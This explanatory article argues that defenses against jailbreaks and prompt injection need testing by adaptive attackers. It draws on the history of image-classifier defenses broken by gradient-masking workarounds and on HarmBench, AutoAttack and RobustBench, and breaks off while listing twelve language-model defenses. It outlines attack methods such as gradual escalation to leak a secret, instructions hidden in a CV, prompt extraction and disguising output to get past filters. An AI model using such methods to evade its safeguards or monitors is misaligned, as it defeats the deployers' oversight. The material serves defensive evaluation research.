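# Why defenses against conversational manipulation must be tested against adaptive attackers

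## Conversational manipulation, defenses and adaptive attackers

In conversational manipulation, a person steers a language model, over several messages, into producing output or taking actions forbidden by the rules of whoever built or deployed it. The model may be a public chatbot, a shop's customer assistant or an agent that runs programs for its user. The term does not cover models manipulating people.

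Developers try to prevent conversational manipulation with defenses such as training, prompts, filters or monitors. Many defenses come with test results in which almost no attack succeeded. The value of these results depends on who the attackers were and what they knew about the defense.

### How a conversation steers a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each time predicting what is likely to follow all the text so far. That text usually starts with a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions about the model's role and limits, followed by all the earlier messages and replies and then the user's latest message. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its developer documentation that its interface is stateless by default, so a developer's program sends the full conversation again with every request. An optional feature, still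 in beta, lets Anthropic store the conversation instead. Either way, the model's reply in the tenth turn (a turn is one message to the model and its reply) builds on the nine turns before it.

Suppose an online shop puts a discount code in its assistant's system prompt so that the assistant can check codes customers enter, and instructs it never to reveal the code. When a customer asks for the code, the assistant refuses. Another customer asks how long the shop's codes usually are, later asks whether they mention a season, and later still asks for help with a word puzzle whose answer is half the code. Each message could come from an ordinary customer, but each reply reveals a little about the code. A check that examines messages one at a time would miss the leak, because the code is disclosed only over the whole conversation.

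Earlier turns can also change how a model treats a later one, so that a request it would refuse on its own arrives as the natural next step. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, measured the effect on four models from 2024. They put the same harmful requests to each model in different ways and recorded how often they succeeded:

| How the attacker asked | Llama-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B |
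|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, directly | 34% | 43% | 12% | 5% |
| Again and again, with minor rewording | 37% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| Gradually, starting from safe related topics | 96% | 82% | 71% | 44% |

The repeated and gradual conversations were of similar length, so length alone does not explain the gap. But the comparison is imperfect because a persistent attacker's conversation fills up with refusals, which may make further refusals more likely. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues fixed the number of turns and varied the order of the preparatory questions. Against Llama-3, questions of rising severity succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 46% for repeated mild questions and 48% for shuffled ones. Against two older Vicuna models, mild questions succeeded exactly as often as escalating ones. Escalation seems to matter a good deal, but not equally for every model.

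A defense's observation scope is how much it can inspect at once, which may be one turn, one conversation or many conversations. The shop's customer could get half the code on Monday and the other half on Tuesday using a different account. Each conversation would then look innocent, even to a monitor that reads it in full, and only a system that links the two could detect the attack.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

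A jailbreak is input from the user that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. The customer who wants the discount code is attempting one. In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, to make it act against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may obey.

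A language model may obey instructions contained in data because it has no built-in boundary between the two. A programmer can make a database treat whatever a customer types as a value, not a command. A language model processes both instructions and data as text from which to predict the next token. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this vulnerability.

People often confuse "jailbreaking" with "prompt injection", as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained. Official vocabulary does not help much, since NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls some attacks by the user "direct prompt injection" and attacks by a third party "indirect prompt injection". For a tester, the important difference is what the attacker can do. A jailbreaker reads every reply and can adjust the next message. Someone who doctors a CV has to write everything in advance and may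 never learn how the model responded, but can still practice on a similar system first.

### Kinds of defense

Safety training changes the model itself by training it further on harmful requests paired with refusals, on people's judgments of which replies are better, or on known attacks. This training is weak against inputs it didn't cover. NIST describes jailbreaks that work because the inputs fall outside the safety training, while the model's much broader general training still lets it understand them.

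Adding prompts as a defense takes fewer resources. The developer writes rules into the system prompt, repeats them, or marks off the user's text so that the model handles it cautiously. The shop's "never reveal the code" is one such defense, and it sits in the same stream of text as the customer's messages. Attackers can also extract such prompts. NIST reports that researchers extracted more than 60% of the prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset, using only a small set of fixed queries.

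Filters stand outside the model and block suspicious input or output. The shop might search every reply for the code, but an attacker can get past this by having the model split the code in two or spell it backwards. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) notes more generally that a jailbroken model can help disguise its own output. Lists of forbidden phrases work even less well because, as David C points out, there are endless ways to reword an attack. Many filters are themselves language models, and NIST warns that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.

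A strict filter also makes an assistant less useful. The shop could stop many attacks by blocking every message that contains the word "discount", but the assistant would then be useless to honest customers. The false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a defense blocks, measures this damage, and a low rate of successful attacks means little without it.

Monitors that assess whole conversations have the scope needed to detect gradual attacks. They can end a conversation, alert a person or lead to an account being closed. Li and colleagues suggest that a monitor update its risk estimate with each turn and call for review once the estimate passes a threshold, rather than wait for the conversation to end. They would then test whether the monitor reacts, how early and how steadily.

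Mazeika and colleagues recommend combining these defenses. NIST also describes designing the system on the assumption that the model will sometimes misbehave. This approach is by far the best one for the shop, which can take the code out of the prompt and have an ordinary program check what customers type. That option doesn't exist when the model learned the forbidden material in training, which is the harder case that most jailbreak research addresses.

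### Static tests and adaptive attackers

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. The simplest form is a static test, in which the tester chooses the attacks before the defense exists or without regard to it. For example, the tester might run a collection of old jailbreaks against the shop's assistant.

An adaptive attacker knows the defense, designs the attack against it and revises the attack after failures. If the shop's filter searches for the exact code, an adaptive attacker tries to get the code out in another form. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that evaluations of language model defenses mostly reused fixed sets of known attacks or ran general-purpose attack programs on small budgets. Such a program can look adaptive because it tries thousands of variants and keeps the better ones, but if nobody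 has adjusted it to the particular defense, it may use all its attempts on an approach the defense blocks and miss one that would work.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. Mazeika and colleagues define it for one forbidden behavior *y* and *N* attempts to bring it about:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(x'_i, y)$$

Here *x'ᵢ* is the model's reply to attempt *i*, and *c* is 1 if the reply counts as a success and 0 if not. Other studies count goals instead of attempts, which can give a very different result. If an attacker has ten goals, tries each ten times and succeeds once on each, the ASR is 10% by attempts and 100% by goals. With either figure, a study needs to report the attack budget, which is the turns, retries, restarts, queries, computing power or hours available to the attacker.

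The judge is the person or model that supplies the value of *c*. It is part of the test, not the defense, so it may have information that no deployed monitor would have. A judge can also be wrong. Nasr and colleagues caution that attackers can fool a model judge, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

### HarmBench

Test results are hard to compare when each test has its own goals and judge. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different set-ups in earlier work on automated attacks, and built HarmBench as a common one. It lists 510 harmful behaviors, 110 of which come with an image, in seven subject areas that include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and copyright. They left out requests that many people make for innocent reasons. They set aside 410 behaviors for testing and prohibited developers of attacks and defenses from tuning on them.

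A hundred of HarmBench's behaviors come with context, such as a profile of a particular person, that makes the request more specific and harder to satisfy with a search engine. In a small check, one of the researchers searched Google for 20 behaviors from each of three lists and found about half of those from two older lists but none of HarmBench's contextual ones.

HarmBench mainly uses a custom-trained language model to judge replies. The judge counts a reply as a success if the tested model clearly tried to do the forbidden thing, even if it did it badly, so a malicious program full of bugs still counts. This separates whether a model complies from how skilled it is. A high attack success rate on HarmBench therefore shows that a model often fails to refuse, but doesn't show that real harm would follow.

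The original comparison tested 18 attacks on 33 models that are now long out of date. Every attack did poorly against at least one model, and every model was weak against at least one attack. Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model against GCG, an attack that automatically searches for strings of text that break a refusal. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% on the Llama 2 7B chat model. The training helped less against attacks unlike GCG, including two in which a second language model writes the prompts, so a tester who used only GCG would have overestimated the defense.

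The list has stayed in use longer than those models. Nasr and colleagues took their jailbreak goals from it in 2025, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still recommends it for developing attacks and defenses side by side. A test with a fixed list of goals can still be adaptive, because the attacker can pursue those goals by any route. However, HarmBench's own procedure grades one reply to one prompt, so a test of conversational manipulation has to add the conversation.

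### Why the strongest attacker counts

The shop might report that its assistant kept the code secret in 99.9% of conversations, but nearly all of those customers wanted shoes and weren't trying to get the code. If one customer who wants the code gets it and posts it online, it is no longer secret, no matter how many other conversations it was kept out of.

The shop's figure describes average-case safety, or how often things go wrong in ordinary use, which is useful to know about a product. Worst-case safety is about the best result any attacker can get within stated limits. Security engineers care about the worst case because attackers choose their inputs and share what works. The limits are set in the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, sees and may do. Without them, testing would be pointless, since an attacker who could rewrite the assistant's software would always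 win.

People disagree about how many resources a test should give the attacker. Nasr and colleagues allow a great deal of computing power and, like cryptographers, would not call a defense secure if a cluster of processors could break it in a day. A shop might accept a defense that costs more to break than the discount is worth, and Nasr and colleagues grant that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. But the shop would then be claiming only that its defense is expensive to break, and it should state how much breaking it would cost.

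The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held in the nineteenth century that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". In the shop's case, the code corresponds to the key, and the filter and the wording of the instructions are the system. Most customers may know nothing about the filter or the instructions, but they can find out by probing, from a published description or from a former employee. If a defense works only until then, nobody can tell how long it will last.

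The order of events favors the attacker as well. The defender has to commit first, by releasing something. The attacker can then study it, fail in private as often as the budget allows, and attack in earnest once something works. A patch starts the sequence again. In symbols, let *d* be the defense, *A* the set of attacks that the threat model permits, and *s*(*a*, *d*) the success rate of attack *a* against *d*. For any attack *a*₀ in *A* that the tester picked in advance,

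$$s(a_0, d) \le \max_{a \in A} s(a, d)$$

A defender needs to know how often the best attack would succeed, but a static test measures only how often a fixed set of attacks does. Its result is a lower bound on the attacker's success rate, though people tend to read it as an upper bound. An adaptive test also gives only a lower bound, since the testers may have missed the best attack, and Nasr and colleagues accept that no experiment of this kind can prove a defense robust. It can only show that a serious attempt to break the defense failed. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could do, and that the results may change as new attacks appear.

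## How defenses of image classifiers failed when attackers adapted

Years before chatbots were common, researchers were using adaptive attacks to test defenses of image classifiers, models that sort pictures into fixed categories such as "cat" or "truck". In three studies from 2017, 2018 and 2020, researchers retested 32 defenses and got past 30 of them, at least in part. The developers of most of these defenses had reported good results.

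Failures are easier to measure with image classifiers than with conversations. A picture of a cat has a known correct label, so nobody needs a judge to decide whether an attack worked. Researchers can also state the attacker's limit as a number, the most that any pixel may change.

### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. The change to a picture can be too small for a person to notice. In symbols, an attacker starts from an image *x* with correct label *y* and looks for an altered image *x'* such that

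$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here *f*(*x'*) is the classifier's label for the altered image, and the expression on the right limits the change to any single color value to *ε*. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny color pictures of ten kinds of object, with *ε* set to 8/255. Color values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each one by at most 8. Researchers also often use MNIST, which contains handwritten digits and is easier, and ImageNet, which contains photographs in a thousand categories and is harder.

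Most studies assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has a full copy of the classifier. Such an attacker can calculate the gradient, which gives, for every color value in the picture, how fast the classifier's error grows as that value rises. The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. It repeats one update:

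$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

- *xᵗ* is the altered image after *t* steps, and *θ* stands for the classifier's internal parameters, which the attack leaves alone.
- *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label *y*, and ∇ₓ*L* is its gradient with respect to the image.
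- sgn keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, and *α* is the size of the step.
- *S* is the set of changes the threat model allows, and Π moves the image back to the nearest allowed one if a step has gone too far.

Suppose a color value starts at 100, can change by at most 8, and moves by 2 at each step. If the loss keeps growing as the value rises, PGD moves the value to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then keeps it there. PGD applies the same procedure to all 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 picture at once. Attackers usually start from a random point within the limit and run the attack several times, because it fails from some starting points.

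Researchers usually score a defense by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right whatever allowed change the attacker makes. Calculating this exactly takes too long for networks of useful size, so they run attacks and count the images the classifier still gets right. Weak attacks miss more of the changes that would fool the classifier, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

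### Ten detectors and an attacker who knew about them

By 2017, many attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had failed, so some researchers tried to detect and reject the examples instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first did not know there was a detector, and the second knew everything about it. The third knew how the developers had trained the detector but had no copy of it, so had to practice on an imitation built for the purpose.

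Two of the detectors, both for MNIST digits, caught almost all attacks by an attacker who was unaware of them. One was a classifier retrained with an eleventh category for adversarial examples, and it caught 98.5% of the attacks. The other was a separate network trained as a detector, and it caught 98%. Carlini and Wagner then attacked each defended system as a whole and succeeded every time, distorting the images only about 10% more than they had to without the defense.

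To attack the classifier and the separate detector together, Carlini and Wagner merged them into one function, *G*. It has the classifier's *N* normal categories with their usual scores, plus one extra category with the score

$$G(x)_{N+1} = \left(Z_D(x) + 1\right)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

where *Z_F*(*x*)ⱼ is the classifier's score for category *j* and *Z_D*(*x*) is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the picture. As long as the classifier's highest score is positive, the extra category wins exactly when the detector raises a flag. Any picture that *G* puts in a normal category has thus got past the detector, and an ordinary attack on *G* fools both parts at once. The exact choice of function mattered a great deal. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious one often made a defense look much stronger than it was.

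Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness, three added a little and two helped only on simple datasets. Six were much less effective than their developers believed even against a strong attack by someone who knew nothing about them, so a better static test would have exposed those six, but not the other four. Carlini and Wagner also tried the two MNIST detectors on CIFAR-10, for which the developers had claimed nothing, and found that catching 70% of attacks meant rejecting 40% of harmless pictures.

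### How gradient masking fakes robustness

PGD uses the gradient to find adversarial examples, so it fails if a defense removes or scrambles the gradient. Researchers call this gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who can find them another way can still fool the classifier.

Gradient masking can happen by accident. A classifier gives each category a score *z*, turns the scores into probabilities *p* and picks the most probable category. If its developer multiplies every score by a thousand, the classifier still makes exactly the same decisions and is exactly as easy to fool. But for the usual loss, cross-entropy, the gradient is

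$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

With such large scores, the probability of the correct category, *p_y*, is almost 1 and the others are almost 0. Every term is then so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model. PGD had almost no success until they divided the scores by a constant, which sharply reduced the measured robustness.

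In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose developers claimed robustness against attackers with white-box access. They excluded defenses that came with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from a defense's design. Some used operations that have no gradient, such as rounding. Others added randomness, so that the gradient changed each time it was computed, or ran such a long chain of calculations that the gradient became vanishingly small or extremely large.

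Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of the seven completely. Their attack on the seventh, Defense-GAN, succeeded 45% of the time. They kept to each defense's original threat model, including its limits on how much an attacker could change the images.

### A differentiable stand-in and an average over randomness

Many defenses clean up a picture before classifying it, for example by compressing it to wipe out small changes. If *g* is the clean-up step and *f* the classifier, the defended system calculates *f*(*g*(*x*)). The attacker can't get a gradient through *g* if it involves rounding. But a clean-up step has to leave the picture looking much the same, so *g*(*x*) is close to *x*, and the attacker can pretend that *g* does nothing when calculating the gradient:

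$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker runs the current picture *x̂* through the real clean-up step, calculates the classifier's gradient at the result and uses that gradient to change *x̂*. Athalye and colleagues called this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. More generally, the attacker replaces any troublesome part of the network with a smooth function that behaves similarly, but only when calculating gradients. The forward pass still uses the real part, and Athalye and colleagues found that using the replacement there too worked far less well or not at all. Each BPDA step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but it still succeeds.

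One of the defenses, thermometer encoding, turned each color value into a row of ones and zeros. On a scale from 0 to 1 with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the color usually leaves the row unchanged, so an attacker has no slope to follow. Athalye and colleagues replaced each abrupt jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp and used the ramp's slope to guide their attack.

Random defenses call for Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. Suppose the defense resizes every picture by a random amount. A gradient calculated for one size may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages over many random draws:

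$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[f_r(x)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

Here *r* stands for the defense's random choices, *f_r* is the classifier when it makes those choices, and *r*₁ to *rₙ* are *n* separate draws. The average points in a direction that works for most draws. Athalye and colleagues needed only ten draws per step against a defense that randomly switched off parts of the network. The developers of the resizing defense had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging reduced that defense's accuracy to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times they tested it.

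The table compares what developers reported for four of the defenses with what Athalye and colleagues measured. The rows use different datasets, so they should not be compared with one another.

| Defense | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, also trained on attacked pictures | 80% | 30% | BPDA |
| Compressing or rebuilding the picture | over 60% | 0% | BPDA and EOT |
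| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
| PixelDefend, which moves a picture towards a more typical one | 46% | 9% | BPDA |

### Thirteen defenses that already had adaptive tests

These studies led more developers to test their defenses against adaptive attacks. Hardly any did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen of the newer defenses, drawn from three leading conferences, and broke all of them. In most cases the defended classifier ended up no more robust than an undefended or simpler one.

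Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the sample was not random. But they chose them before knowing the results and reported on every one. They contacted all the developers, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked. None of the attacks needed a new technique. Developers had often tested their own defense with an "adaptive" attack that had broken an earlier one, without redesigning the attack.

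One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, hid its gradients on purpose. A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, and this defense keeps only the *k* largest outputs of a layer:

$$\phi_k(\mathbf{y})_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } \mathbf{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here **y** is the list of outputs from the layer. In the version with the best reported results, the layer keeps one output in ten. A tiny change to the picture can alter which outputs it keeps, making the network's scores jump. Between jumps, the scores hardly change. The gradient describes only the flat stretch around the current picture, so it gives no information about the jump beyond it.

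The developers reported 13.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary network with this change, and 50.0% for one also trained on attacked pictures. They ran gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without repeats. They also tried transfer attacks, in which the attacker finds adversarial examples on a different network and then uses them on the target. They thought this was the strongest attack available without gradients. Tramèr and colleagues point out that transfer attacks are often weak, because two networks with the same design can differ considerably after training.

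Tramèr and colleagues began with ordinary PGD, but with 400 steps. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to succeed only by luck. They plotted the loss around a single picture and saw flat stretches with sudden jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1%. They therefore measured the slope over a wider area, estimating the average gradient at each step from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the picture, with perturbations about as large as the threat model allowed. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the one trained on attacked pictures.

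The second figure is worse for the defense because training on attacked pictures normally gives a network some protection, and k-Winners-Take-All had removed that protection. Anyone who trusted the reported 50.0% and added the defense would have made their classifier less secure.

#### What made the attacks work

Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the whole defense, or something very close to it, instead of one part at a time. In one defense based on error-correcting codes, a redundant final step made attacks fail. The step calculated log(exp(*y*)), which mathematically equals *y*, but computing it made the gradients unstable. Once Tramèr and colleagues removed the step, they broke the defense.

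Tramèr and colleagues also prefer simple attacks, because it is easier to find out why a simple one failed. One defense they tested combined three networks, four scores, a lot of randomness and a detector. Its developers had let the attacker change each MNIST pixel by half of its full range, which is enough to turn every picture the same shade of gray, yet their attacks did not bring accuracy down to zero. No classifier can tell identical gray squares apart, so the attacks must have been flawed. Tramèr and colleagues tried random changes instead, and accuracy fell below 50% after a few thousand tries. When a defense has many parts, they suggest finding the one or two it depends on and attacking those.

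Finally, the attacker's objective has to match real success. PGD maximizes a loss, and if a high loss doesn't mean a successful attack, even a perfect search can fail. Tramèr and colleagues found this mistake in a test of a detector that adds random noise to a picture and checks whether the classifier's scores change in an unusual way. PGD produces pictures that the classifier mislabels with abnormally high confidence, so the detector catches them. It also catches attacks that make the smallest possible change, because their pictures only just cross into the wrong category and noise pushes them back. The developers added EOT to PGD and reported detecting 71.4% of attacks, but EOT had left the confidence as abnormal as before.

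Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective. They took a normal picture *xₜ* from another category and searched for an altered picture *x'* with nearly the same scores, by minimizing

$$\left\| z(x') - z(x_t) \right\|_2^2$$

where *z* is the classifier's list of scores. A picture that scores like a normal one is hard to tell from a normal one. This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the altered pictures. With EOT added to the new objective it caught none, fewer than the harmless pictures it flagged by mistake.

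### When an adaptive attack does no better than a naive one

An attacker who knows about a defense can always ignore that knowledge. Anything a naive attacker can do, an adaptive attacker can do too, so the best adaptive attack must succeed at least as often as the best naive one. If *s*(*a*, *d*) is again the success rate of attack *a* against defense *d*, then

$$\max_{a \in A_{\text{naive}}} s(a, d) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A_{\text{adaptive}}} s(a, d)$$

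If a study's adaptive attack succeeds less often than a naive one, it can't be the best attack available, and the study's estimate of robustness is too high. A tie is also suspicious, because knowing how a defense works normally helps an attacker. It suggests that the testers haven't found a way to use what they know, unless the naive attack already succeeds nearly every time.

White-box attacks should lower a model's accuracy more than transfer attacks do, because the attacker knows more about the model. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fit this pattern, with 64% accuracy against transfer attacks and 46% against white-box attacks. Thermometer encoding instead kept 80% accuracy against its developers' own white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial examples transferred from another model. Athalye and colleagues took this as a sign of gradient masking, and used BPDA to reduce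 accuracy to 30%.

They list this among five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- Attacks without access to the classifier's internals work better than attacks with it.
- An attacker who may change the picture without limit still doesn't always succeed.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

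Many researchers went on to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defense was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, a defense that adds random noise inside the network and had shown none of the five signs. On a hundred ImageNet categories, the defense raised accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack used EOT to average over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than without the defense. The signs are good reasons to distrust a result, but a defense that shows none of them still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

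### What AutoAttack and RobustBench standardized

Designing a new attack for every defense takes skill and time, and developers have little incentive to do it well. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that testers wouldn't have to make any choices. It combines four attacks and runs each one only on the pictures that the previous ones failed to break. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. They start with large steps to explore, and halve the step size when too few recent steps have raised the loss or when the best result has stopped improving. One of them uses a new loss that doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by a constant, so rescaling the scores no longer defeats the attack. The third attack looks for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

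Croce and Hein ran the same attack, AutoAttack, on more than 50 models from 35 papers without adjusting it to each model. In all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. Many developers had therefore overestimated their defenses simply because they had run standard attacks badly. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense.

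*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used AutoAttack to build a public leaderboard. The people who run the leaderboard test every model with the same attacks under the same limits. If another attack lowers a model's accuracy further, the leaderboard shows that lower figure too. Before this, a reader could not easily tell whether one defense was better than another or had just faced weaker attacks.

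RobustBench excluded models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly and models that run an optimization loop each time they classify an image, because Croce and colleagues had no standard attack that worked reliably on them. They think most such defenses make gradient attacks harder without adding much real robustness, but they accept that the restriction could exclude some good ideas.

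The standard test can overestimate robustness even for an eligible model. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a k-Winners-Take-All model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% and measured 18.5%. Square Attack had done much better than the gradient attacks run before it, which is one of the warning signs. When they ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack had exposed most of the exaggeration in the reported figure, but its own estimate was still more than twice as high as the accuracy they found with the extra restarts. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2% beyond the gradient attacks.

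Developers who rely on a fixed test such as AutoAttack may also unintentionally build defenses that do well against it and badly against anything else. RobustBench therefore invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which its website describes as impossible to standardize "by definition". Tramèr and colleagues also held that nobody can automate such attacks.

### What held up

Two of the nine defenses from ICLR 2018 survived, and both used adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacked pictures with their correct labels. The stronger of them was the method of Mądry and colleagues. Ordinary training looks for the parameters *θ* that make the average loss as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that calculation:

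$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\; \max_{\delta_i \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

Here *x*₁ to *xₘ* are the training pictures and *y*₁ to *yₘ* their correct labels. The inner part looks for the allowed change *δᵢ* that most increases the classifier's error on picture *xᵢ*. The outer part adjusts the classifier to reduce that error. In practice, the program runs PGD on a batch of pictures, trains the classifier on the results, then runs PGD against the updated classifier on the next batch. The attacks therefore adapt to the defense throughout training, which doesn't happen if the developer collects adversarial examples once and trains on those.

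Adversarial training is only as good as the attack used during training. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD was good enough. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses were all very similar, with none far higher than the rest. This suggests that a much better attack would be hard to find using gradients, though it doesn't rule one out. The thermometer encoding defense also used adversarial training, but with a weaker attack that could not handle the encoding properly. The resulting model was less robust than one given the same kind of training without the encoding.

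Mądry and colleagues reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a time when other developers were reporting 80%. Athalye and colleagues tried to break the model and measured 47%, which confirmed the claim. By 2021 the best model on RobustBench had reached 66.56%, and the leading entries were still refinements of Mądry and colleagues' method, with additions such as extra training data.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, tested against attackers who may change each color value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. The most robust model has 75.28% robust accuracy. It labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. After most of a decade of work, an attacker can still make even this model mislabel about a quarter of these tiny pictures. The true share could be higher, because the robust accuracy was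 measured with AutoAttack and is therefore an upper bound. The 98 models date from 2018 to 2024, so the comparison would miss any later advance that nobody had submitted to RobustBench.

Robust accuracy is lower on harder datasets. It averages 32% across 38 models for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories instead of ten, and 47% across 30 ImageNet models, which were tested with a limit half as large. Bunzel is mainly concerned with the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures, which papers on robustness seldom report. CIFAR-10 models for the 8/255 limit are on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, partly because robust models often use older designs. Compared with ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design, they lose about 7.6 points.

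Certified defenses offer a stronger kind of result. Instead of attacking a picture and failing, their developers prove that no allowed change can alter its label. One approach, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the picture and takes a vote. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, the mathematics guarantees, with very high probability, that no change below a certain size could have reversed the vote. Randomness is a real part of the protection here, not a way of hiding the gradient. Counting the pictures with such a proof gives a lower bound, so the true robust accuracy lies between two measurable numbers:

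$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

A certified defense guarantees a minimum accuracy against any attack, including future ones, that stays within a set limit on changes to the image. But the guaranteed accuracy is often low. Croce and colleagues note that certificates can greatly underestimate a model's robustness, especially when the developers didn't train it with certification in mind. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that certified defenses could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the attacker was allowed large changes.

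Both methods depend on an exact description of what the attacker may do. Athalye and colleagues note that training against small changes to every color value gives only limited protection against attacks limited by a different measure, such as the total change across the picture. A certificate likewise covers only the changes named in the proof. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score on their leaderboard does not make a model safe to deploy, because real attackers may alter pictures in ways that no such limit describes.

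## Whether language model defenses fail in the same way

Most language model defenses have failed much as the image defenses did, once someone tailored attacks to them. The main evidence is a study from October 2025 in which Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had broken image defenses years earlier. Nasr and colleagues published the study at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer security conference.

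The attacks were single prompts or pieces of text planted where a model would read them. None was a conversation, so applying the result to conversational manipulation requires further argument.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

The twelve defenses belong to four families:

- Prompting defenses add instructions or markers to the model's input. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO uses an automated search to find a protective prompt.
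- Training defenses (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model further on attacks that the developers generated.
- Filters (Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are separate models that label text as safe or unsafe.
- Secret-knowledge defenses rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs an agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent takes any of the same actions again, they probably came from planted instructions.

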